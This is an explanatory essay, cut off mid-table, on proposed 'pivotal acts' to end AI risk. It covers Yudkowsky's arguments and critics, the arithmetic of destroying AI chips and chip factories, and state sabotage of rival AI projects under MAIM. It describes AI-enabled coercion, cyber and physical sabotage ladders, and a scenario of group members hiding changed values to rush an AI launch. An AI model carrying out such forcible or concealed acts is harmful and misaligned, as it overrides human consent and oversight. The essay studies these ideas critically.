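# Proposed pivotal acts, from destroying AI chips to setting industry standards

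## What a pivotal act is and why some think one is needed

A pivotal act is an action that decisively settles the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) in humanity's favour, or makes that much more likely. The term usually refers to something people do with the help of a powerful AI. The danger is that a company, government or other group will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything, and be unable to control it. Such an AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Alignment research, the study of how to make an AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, tries to prevent this. But even if one developer succeeds, another group can build its own AI and skip the precautions. A pivotal act would end what researchers call the acute risk period, the time during which some group could build a fatal AI and nothing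 reliably prevents it.

Proposals range from destroying the world's AI chips (the processors used to train and run AI models) to publishing alignment techniques and agreeing on industry standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term and made the best-known argument that humanity needs such an act. Other researchers who share much of his worry reject the argument, and some would rather drop the term.

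### A deliberately narrow term

In 2015, Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and alignment research. The time span excludes any act whose effects fade, which on that scale means nearly everything people do.

Researchers first used "pivotal" for both rescues and catastrophes, but then found that they had no clear name for the winning moves alone. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to events that decisively settle a win or drastically raise its probability, and they called the disasters existential catastrophes instead. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the term spread quickly after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the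 definition.

Yudkowsky illustrates the definition with a deck of cards. The deck holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards, which stand for lesser AIs such as chess programs and voice assistants. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. The dealing continues through any number of lesser cards until an ace appears or some card stops the deck. A joker that kept every ace from appearing would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Neither a card that slowed the dealing by 1% nor one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be pivotal, though Yudkowsky calls the second highly desirable.

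This leaves a wide middle unclassified, including a card worth ten percentage points. Twenty cards worth one point each would together raise 50% to 70%, a large gain in safety that also has no name. Yudkowsky sets small gains aside more because of how people argue than because of the arithmetic.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that its users should resist stretching it. Suppose a funder who worries about extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write a paper that is sure to get finished, say on self-driving lorries and unemployment. The applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth sours relations between countries, and that sour relations make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every link holds, the paper is one small contribution among thousands and has almost no effect of its own on survival. Yudkowsky makes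 the same point about an imagined AI that, for safety, may only confirm whether a chosen theorem has a proof. It would advance mathematics, which may help alignment, but the danger would be unchanged. He thinks copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them at enormous speed is different, because no such researchers would exist otherwise.

The entry closes the matter with lists of examples.

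| Class | Arbital's examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones; a limited AI that can copy people into computers and run them at speeds closer to an AI's; a limited AI that can prevent all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage; a limited AI that can build nanotechnology offering a direct route to one of the others |
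| Borderline | A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings anyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120 |
| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; a very expensive method that adds about 5 IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart; making a billion dollars on the stock market; self-driving cars that put professional drivers out of work |

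Yudkowsky doesn't explain why he treats a watchful world government as only a borderline case, even though it is the example closest to what many people would propose. Perhaps he doubted that any government could keep watch for long enough.

One item on the list, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has since been achieved. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This fits Arbital's classification well, because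 the proof did not stop anyone who could build a dangerous AI from building one, and it taught nobody how to align one.

People most often stretch the term by applying it to delays. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* is largely a complaint that people use the word for anything that would hold up AGI for a few years or decades. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it. Without such a plan, the delay only postpones the disaster. But if some plan would succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then six years is enough.

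### The argument from catch-up

Why would anyone think that humanity needs something so drastic? In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a written conversation, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo taking the more hopeful side. Near the start Yudkowsky sketched the case for a pivotal act. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Some actor builds AGI, and could scale it up to a dangerously superhuman level.
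2. For a while only a very few actors have it, few enough that they could all decide not to scale it up that far. In the best case this lasts between three months and two years.
3. After that too many actors have it. One of them is careless and scales it up anyway, and the result destroys the world.
4. So somebody must use the time in step 2 to do something that stops the later actors.
5. People cannot do this unaided. If they could, they could do it today.
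6. So the first actor or actors must do it with their AGI, which they must have aligned well enough for that one job.

The best case in step 2 already assumes that the leading actors have solved many social problems among themselves. Yudkowsky adds that no strong enough act is within the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without others dismissing them as extreme. He therefore uses melting all the world's graphics processors as a stand-in for the act he really has in mind. He says the real act would be easier to align, but nobody else can check this because he hasn't disclosed what it is.

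Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, has heard a blunter version from dozens of people, and in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he breaks it into three claims. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The third concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. Critch rejects the conclusion but accepts both premises, except that he would change the second to say that *the world* allows other projects to keep running. That change leaves open the possibility that someone other than the first developer might stop them.

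A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, and that would still stop every later dangerous AI. Yudkowsky holds that no such act exists. He argues that stopping every other group on Earth takes a great deal of power, because some of them are about as capable as the group that acts first and do not want to stop. An AI with that much power can be safe only if its builders have aligned it. Systems that are safe because they are weak are easy to find, but Arbital's two examples, Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, would not stop a careless developer. On this view, the practical problem is to find the least dangerous AI that could still carry out a pivotal act.

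Much of this depends on step 5, which is too quick an inference from what people have not done to what they cannot do. Governments have the physical means to close large data centres without any help from AI, but they lack agreement. An AI that helped them agree would not have to overpower anybody, and it would not obviously have to be dangerous. Yudkowsky would reply that agreement on this scale cannot be achieved, and he may be right. But that is a political forecast, which can change within a year, and it does not establish how much intelligence the act requires.

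Ngo also asked whether an AI could become far better than people at mathematics, say, without acquiring the goals and skills that would make it a threat. Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove one theorem somewhat beyond human reach. If aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof, he said, building such a system would be a plausible way to save the world. Five years later an AI helped to produce a machine-readable proof of this kind, and no catastrophe followed. That is some evidence for Ngo's view of how much intellectual work an AI can do before it becomes a mortal danger. It doesn't help the search for a weak pivotal act, because the aliens' offer was hypothetical and nobody has found another way to use a theorem to protect the world from a careless developer.

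### How far behind the followers are

The catch-up time is the only number in the argument that researchers can now roughly measure. They look at how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which usually come first. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the models. The delay gives an idea of how long only a few actors have a capability.

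Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored open-weight and closed models on a common index of general ability and looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives similar average lags of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

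The gap is wider for hacking, an ability that would interest anyone who might want to sabotage a rival. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), written for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared the best open-weight model with closed models' past results and found a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two slightly older open models earlier in the year. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

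These measured leads fall towards the short end of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years, which supports his point that a lead does not last. But the comparison is loose. The real lead could be longer, because Raschka could date only public models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company might also never release its first AGI, and followers could not then catch up by training their own models on its output. On the other hand, a rival company with a closed model may catch up sooner than open-weight models do. No one has built a system that could destroy the world, so no one has measured how long a second group would need to reproduce one.

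Still, if the lag stays about where it is, the first developer of AGI would have about half a year to act before the capability was available to anyone with enough hardware. States rarely negotiate a major treaty that quickly, so anyone who hopes to end the acute risk period by agreement would have to start well before the first AGI exists.

### Researchers who deny the need

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, though he first lists nineteen points of agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that this could look like an abrupt coup, and that persuading the world not to build powerful AI is a hard political problem.

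Christiano argues that aligned AIs can lower the risk in several ways at once. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up "free energy", his term for the unclaimed resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. The total risk can fall a long way without any one of these being decisive. He expects AIs to be useful for such work, including alignment research, before they become catastrophically dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky expects the danger to arrive first or at the same time.

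Better research and vivid demonstrations help with the careless developer in step 3 only if that developer pays attention to them. The point about free energy is more promising because it applies even if the developer ignores them. If an unaligned AI arrived late, aligned AIs would already hold much of the money and computing power and would have fixed the easy security holes. Whether it could still overpower them depends on how attack compares with defence among advanced AIs, which Christiano does not try to settle. He says that he states most of his disagreements without argument.

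Christiano's second objection is that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give one AI laboratory overwhelming force. The laboratory would be meant to use this force for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers, but it could also use it to dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. Christiano expects governments to respond more strongly than Yudkowsky does. He argues that preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how the politics will go, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. Political success would be unusual by historical standards, but Christiano still gives it much higher odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route.

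In the same year, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each argument in Yudkowsky's published list of reasons to expect ruin from AGI. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists the necessity of a pivotal act among the four claims that met with the most disagreement. The team accepted that somebody has to end the acute risk period, but objected to the assumption that a small number of actors would end it through a discrete, unilateral action.

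The individual comments vary more than that summary suggests. One member mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and disliked only the word "act", because it sounds like a single fast move and a strategy that unfolds at human speed would probably be enough. Another thought that the risk period had to be ended but that people could do this without an AGI. The sharpest critic listed better uses for an AGI, such as helping people to obtain stronger restrictions, explaining the risks of misalignment, and drafting better regulation. This member also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny group responsible for saving the world, writing that in reality a tiny group will want to build a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, and the vast majority of people would support not building it.

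The team was divided over the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. Some members agreed with it if a pivotal act means a discrete, powerful move that radically changes the situation, or if the act must prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Under either condition, the claim is nearly true by definition. It is more open to question if the act only has to keep careless developers from reaching the dangerous level. One member disagreed outright, arguing that there may be engineering solutions that don't involve a highly capable general-purpose agent. Others suggested that narrow AI could help people cooperate, or that cooperation among Western laboratories alone might be enough to end the risk period or at least gain time.

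The ratings come from eight anonymous people at one company, so they can't be taken as the view of the field. The company is a leading developer and has its own reasons to dislike a story in which the leading developer attacks everyone else. Some of the eight rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's text, and the team concedes that its scores mix up whether an argument is true with how much it matters. The exercise does show that these researchers want the same result as Yudkowsky but disagree with him about how many people, and how many steps, it takes to get there.

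Another criticism is that the concept should be dropped altogether. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic compares AI with a nuclear power station. The critic admits that commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but says most of a station's safety comes from layered precautions at many different points, which stop failures from spreading. In the critic's view, searching for heroic acts directs attention to the wrong kind of safety. A defender of the concept answers that people who rely on a rule of thumb like this get no warning when a situation is the exception, and that people who stay vague never have to plan or face trade-offs. The second point is stronger, because a set of helpful measures may or may not be enough to end the acute risk period, and someone has to work out whether it is, for a voluntary industry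 standard as much as for an attack on the world's chips.

### Five questions and a scale of force

To compare proposals this different, it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

- What does the proposal do to people who have not agreed to it?
- Who decides, and with what legitimacy? Legitimacy here means that those who act have a right to decide for the people affected, and that those people accept that they have it.
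- What AI capability does it need? If the AI must be strong enough to be dangerous, someone has to align it first.
- How much time or safety does it gain, and what would anyone do with the time?
- Can anybody undo it if it turns out to have been a mistake?

Critch counts a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, and he describes four things a group with AGI might do to its competitors. Cyber sabotage means hacking into their computers and destroying their data. Physical sabotage means releasing tiny robots that find and destroy the hardware AI depends on, without directly harming any humans. Social sabotage means generating mass media campaigns to get the competitors shut down by legal means. The group could also make threats, demonstrating one of these powers and bargaining with its competitors to shut down "or else".

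Critch is right to call these cases forcible, even though nobody has to get hurt in any of them. His definition fits private groups better than states. A government that closes a data centre under a valid law probably does not violate anyone's property in Critch's sense, yet the owner has no more choice than the victim of a hack. This reference's own scale, which follows, therefore has a separate step for legal compulsion. It runs from the most forceful methods to the least.

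| Step | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Physically destroying the means of building AI | Robots that wreck AI hardware everywhere |
| Sabotage or threats | Disabling particular projects, or frightening their owners into stopping | Hacking a competitor and wiping its data |
| Legal compulsion | Making people comply through law | A state that orders a data centre to close |
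| Influence without consent | Changing what people believe or want by means they have not accepted or do not notice | A covert mass persuasion campaign |
| Offers that people can refuse | Giving others something that they may use or ignore | A published alignment technique |

The top three steps are coercion, which means making people comply, or overriding them, by destruction, threats or legal compulsion. A proposal can occupy several steps. States might enforce a treaty by law against companies at home and by threats against countries that refuse to sign. Critch's social sabotage begins as influence without consent and, if it works, ends in a legal order. The scale ranks only force, and the second question covers legitimacy. A parliament that orders an AI company to shut down uses more force than a company that secretly floods social media with propaganda against its rivals, but the parliament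 has a far better claim to make the decision.

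## Destroying the world's AI chips

The most forceful and best-known proposal is to melt every GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that most AI runs on. Yudkowsky offered the idea as an example in his 2021 debate with Richard Ngo and again in 2022, as "burn all GPUs", in his list of reasons to expect ruin from AGI. Both times he made clear that he doesn't recommend it.

### What the example is for

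In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky's example is using an AGI to build self-replicating nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, and releasing them into the open air to melt GPUs and do nothing else. He chose this stand-in because he thought it was about as powerful, and about as far outside the Overton window, as any act that would stop every later developer. It also lets him tell anyone who is outraged that he has no plan to do it.

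His objection to actually doing it is technical. The machines would have to work everywhere in the outside world, and the AI would have to handle details that nobody can list in advance, all in the way its builders want. He therefore thinks an AI for this task would be harder to align than one for his undisclosed alternative.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky called burning the GPUs a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to perform a pivotal act. He also used the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He wrote that many clever ideas immediately fail this test because either the resulting system couldn't do anything so powerful or, if it could, it wouldn't be easy to align.

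This test is stricter than his argument supports. An overestimate sets an upper limit on the power a pivotal act needs, but the test requires a lower limit. If a gentler act would be enough, an alignment technique could fail the test and still be good enough. How mild the overestimate is matters a great deal, and only Yudkowsky knows what he is comparing it with.

### What the machines would have to do

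Most of the chips would be easy to find. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and they keep much of it in enormous buildings. The rest would be harder to find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's share by two independent methods, and both gave the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. But ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten, partly because sales of smuggled chips aren't publicly reported.

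A search for the world's AI chips would have to find nearly all of them. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI was then using about 1.7 million. If a search had missed 8.5% of the total, anyone who could gather the remaining chips in one place would have had as much computing power as OpenAI was using.

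The machines would also need to distinguish AI chips from other chips, and they couldn't do this just by looking for GPUs. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder with specialised chips that are not GPUs. Many GPUs are also in gaming computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting AI chips excludes those, along with the chips in self-driving cars, but notes that some people use gaming GPUs for AI. That exclusion may keep a dataset tidy, but a swarm that followed it would leave usable AI hardware in people's homes.

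One participant in an online discussion of the example considered a simpler rule, to destroy anything that performs more than 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but pointed out that it would need an exception for humans, whose brains may well exceed the limit. The remark was partly a joke, but it shows why alignment researchers worry about instructions that look complete.

The machines could kill people without attacking them, for example by melting a processor in a moving car or beside a patient. They would therefore have to determine what each chip was doing before destroying it. They would also have to stop copying themselves at the right time. Yudkowsky remarks that an AI developer could not practise by failing a thousand times to burn all the GPUs, because people would notice.

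Nothing like these machines exists. Chemists have made molecular motors, and laboratories have folded DNA into devices that change shape on a signal, but these work under controlled conditions and do not reproduce. The only self-replicating machines of roughly this size that survive in the open are living cells, and no bacterium can recognise a processor. Yudkowsky thinks that physics permits far more capable machines and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design them. He may be right about the physics, but the AI would still have to invent most of a field of engineering and get its first large-scale use right. He calls designing nanosystems a lethally dangerous job to give a superintelligence, though in his view less dangerous than having one write AI code or model human psychology in great detail.

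### How soon the chips would return

Suppose the machines destroyed every AI chip but left the factories alone. Let S be the computing power of all the chips sold before the attack, and suppose this total had been growing by a factor of g each year. A year before the attack it was S/g, so the factories produced S(1 − 1/g) over that year. At that rate, they would need g/(g − 1) years to make S again. If the total had been tripling every year, they would need 1.5 years.

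Better algorithms shorten the time needed to recover, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose the destroyed chips had a total computing power of S, and that this total had been growing by a factor of g each year. If factories keep producing at the previous year's rate, they will have made S(1 − 1/g)t after t years. If the computing power needed for the same performance falls threefold a year, S/3ᵗ will by then be enough to do what S did at the start. With g = 3, the two amounts are equal after about 0.7 years.

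Those round numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. More recent figures in *AI chips*, a collection of Epoch AI's data, put annual growth at 2.6-fold. That raises the rebuilding time to a little over 1.6 years, or just under nine months if algorithms also improve.

The threefold figure for algorithms is rougher. A post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling cost of running models. A researcher called Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, went as high as 6.3-fold. Using that highest figure in the equation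 shortens the delay from about nine months to about seven, so the result does not depend much on which estimate is right.

The length of the delay depends more on how many chips the factories make afterwards. The calculation so far holds production at the previous year's level, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of everything the world had bought by the end of 2025. At this growth rate, the total stock doubles about every nine months, so the next nine months' production equals everything that exists today. If growth continued, factories would therefore replace all the chips in about nine months, even without better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving, the lost capability would return in about six months.

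| Assumptions | Same algorithms | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock had tripled in a year; output stays level | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Stock had grown 2.6-fold; output stays level | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Stock had grown 2.6-fold; output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| No factories for three years, then output as in the second row | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
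| No factories for five years, then output as in the second row | 6.6 years | 5.0 years |

The capacity to run AI agents, which a company needs if it wants thousands of AI workers, might recover sooner than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. If chip output then stayed level, it would replace the lost capacity in about 1.3 years, even without better algorithms. Recovery could be this fast because the newest chips, which factories would already know how to make, provide most of this capacity. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents but only half of the raw computing power, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

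These times are all for restoring the whole world's capability, but a dangerous AI project needs only its own share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a government sent every new chip to one developer, and chip output stayed level while algorithms improved, that developer would have the equivalent of OpenAI's share of the old stock in seven to ten weeks, plus the time to install the hardware. This short recovery time is the most damaging result for the proposal. The first group to recover would also know that somebody had just destroyed its chips, and would probably be in a hurry.

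Companies might slow the recovery by hesitating to spend billions on hardware that could melt again. Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so the threefold yearly improvement would surely slow without them. But the boom in production would speed the recovery, because a fast-growing industry can replace its past output quickly. If the stock were growing by only 50% a year, rebuilding it at a constant rate of production would take three years.

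### Destroying the factories as well

Chip factories are much better targets than chips because there are far fewer factories. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. Destroying its plants would not require nanotechnology, but it would kill people unless somebody evacuated the plants first. It would also be an attack on a place with a government and allies.

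The delay would then depend almost entirely on how long it took to build new factories. An advanced chip factory takes years to build even when the rest of the industry is healthy, and nobody has ever had to replace most of the industry at once. The table uses rebuilding times of three years and, more pessimistically, five. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed for today's capability would fall to one twenty-seventh in three years, and the new factories could supply that in about three weeks. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in a world without chips, so the true figure should be somewhere between those in the two columns.

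The same arithmetic makes the search for existing chips harder. If one twenty-seventh of the old stock could do what the whole stock does today, a swarm that missed 4% of the chips would have failed within three years, whether or not any factories remained. The missed chips might still be working then, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years.

People have disagreed about whether a delay of this kind would count as pivotal. In a discussion in late 2021, someone proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. Someone else replied that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or learned to build AGI on the old server farms. The proposer answered that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would multiply the time available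 for solving alignment by five to twenty. This is a fair answer if researchers can use the time, but they would be working in a world that had just suffered a nuclear attack, without the chips they use for experiments.

### Keeping the chips away

A swarm that melts every chip and then stops would delay AGI development only until the chips were rebuilt. Stopping is one of the properties that would make the machines safe, but it also makes the act too weak. A stronger version came up in the same discussion, in which the nanomachines stay in place and prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the ban.

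Chip designers would look for ways around the nanomachines. One critic pointed out that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, can do much of the same work as AI chips, and that researchers had already made a large group of CPUs competitive with the GPUs of the time. Engineers could also study which features the nanomachines detected and design an AI chip without them. Others asked about computing spread across thousands of ordinary computers, each too small to attract attention. The nanomachines' controllers would have to keep revising the definition of a forbidden chip, and each revision would probably cover more of the equipment that ordinary life depends on.

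A defender of the example replied that further moves might indeed be necessary, but that anyone with these powers could make them. The defender is technically right, but concedes much of another critic's objection, which is that any real pivotal act would require the AI team to become an AGI-powered world government. Somebody would have to decide what people in every country may build, and enforce that decision for as long as the danger lasted. The enforcers would also have a general-purpose weapon, since, as Yudkowsky says, machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably be used to melt other things, or to threaten to, with little extra difficulty.

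Destroying all AI chips would also mean destroying the ones that run the AI directing the swarm. If its owners spare their own chips, they become the only people with advanced AI. If they destroy those as well, they must trust the swarm to enforce the ban with nobody able to correct it, and a mistake in its definition of a chip might be impossible to undo.

It is also unclear how a private group could get that far. In late 2021 a sceptic predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team as soon as it acted and force the AGI to pursue other goals. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't see a realistic path. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The sceptic doubted that this would help, because larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would face enormous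 legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed other people's property. An AGI that could resist all of that would amount to the world government of the previous objection.

### Hurry without rivals

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that even if the ban held, the group in charge might not have all the time it needed to build a safe superintelligence, because its own members can have reasons to rush.

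Cederborg sets up the case with assumptions that favour the group. A project to enhance human intelligence produces several generations of ever smarter people, and as a precaution only a quarter of them receive each new version of the method. They build a limited AI that uploads them (copies their minds into a computer), keeps them sane, gives them unlimited time and removes the threat from every competing project. If a majority votes for it, the limited AI will let them launch a second, far more powerful AI that acts on the whole world according to a goal they choose. A popular proposal for that goal already exists, and nobody has found a flaw in it.

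Then the newest generation discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away its members' say. Its members can best protect what they now care about by getting the powerful AI launched soon, while they still have influence over the details. They are also the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can honestly argue that waiting is dangerous, since the next generation might have even stranger values and hide them. So the group may launch an AI with a goal that nobody has studied properly.

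Cederborg gives an example of how such a goal might be flawed. One prominent proposal would have an AI do what a kind of parliament representing everyone's idealised wishes would agree on. This would have given the most influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the flaw went unnoticed for years. Cederborg thinks the result would have been far worse than extinction.

The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg admits that every added detail makes it less likely. In a simpler and more convincing version, ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching the powerful one takes a two-thirds majority. If a majority is big enough today but shrinking every year, it has a reason to act before it loses the chance. Any company or government that held the only permitted AI would face similar pressures from elections, successions and internal quarrels. This doesn't prove that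 the time would be short, but people might not use all the time that the rebuilding calculation gives them.

### What everyone else would lose

Even a perfectly accurate swarm would mostly affect people who were not racing to build AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest serves smaller developers, image and audio generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Perhaps few people would mind losing the social media systems, but biologists would also lose their models, and a hospital that relies on AI to read scans would lose that help whether it owned or rented the hardware.

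Destroying the chips would also be enormously wasteful. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and the owners would want compensation. Most of them would be American. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an American company that carried out the act would mostly be destroying other Americans' property.

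A government that shut down the same chips by law could exempt hospitals, compensate the owners and give a year's notice. A group that planned to melt the chips would have to act without warning, because owners would use even a day's notice to hide them.

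## Sabotage and strikes by states against rival AI projects

A government can close data centres by law only inside its own borders. If it fears an AI project in another country, it can negotiate with that country or threaten to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will make such threats and argues that the threats could keep the peace. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

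MAIM needs no advanced AI, because states already have spies, hackers and missiles. It is therefore a good test of Yudkowsky's claim that people need an AGI to stop later developers. In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky himself urged states to agree on a halt and enforce it by airstrike if necessary. MAIM requires no agreement, and each state acts for itself.

### How mutual sabotage would work

The argument is that if only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons quickly enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear arms. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals might die along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before the state could finish it. A state that expected this would have less reason to start the project.

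Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research and each generation designs the next. A country only months behind might then never catch up. Starting a recursion is the main red line they propose, a step that would provoke sabotage.

The response would escalate in stages:

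1. Spying on the project to find out how advanced it is.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each stage gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a milder method is enough, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out.

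*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default, and that these are stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to tell one another what would provoke them, accept inspections, build data centres far from towns, and leave them unfortified so that they remain easy to destroy. There is a precedent for this deliberate vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

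The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made that balance work. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming and knows who did it, enough weapons survive to retaliate, and the retaliation will almost certainly succeed. The weapons also stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. They conclude that MAIM lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and may lack the other three.

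Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say it works by pre-emption, like the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't require a surviving arsenal or knowledge of who carried out the sabotage. This answers some of the seven points but makes two others more serious, because a state that pre-empts must judge a project its rival is trying to hide, while one that retaliates can hardly mistake the attack it has already suffered. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM is built on striking first.

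### When a strike would look worthwhile

In a simple model, a government attacks a rival AI project if it believes that q × p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the project ends in domination or disaster, L is the loss if it does, q is the chance that an attack prevents that outcome, and C is the expected harm from retaliation.

Suppose that L is 100 on some scale and C is 10. The rival has one visible data centre and has clearly crossed the red line. The attacker thinks the project has a 50% chance of ending badly and that sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing that. A strike then has an expected benefit of 30, which is greater than C. Any one of three changes to this case would make the strike no longer worthwhile.

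| Situation | p | q | q × p × L | Strike if C is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visible site, clear red line | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 | Yes |
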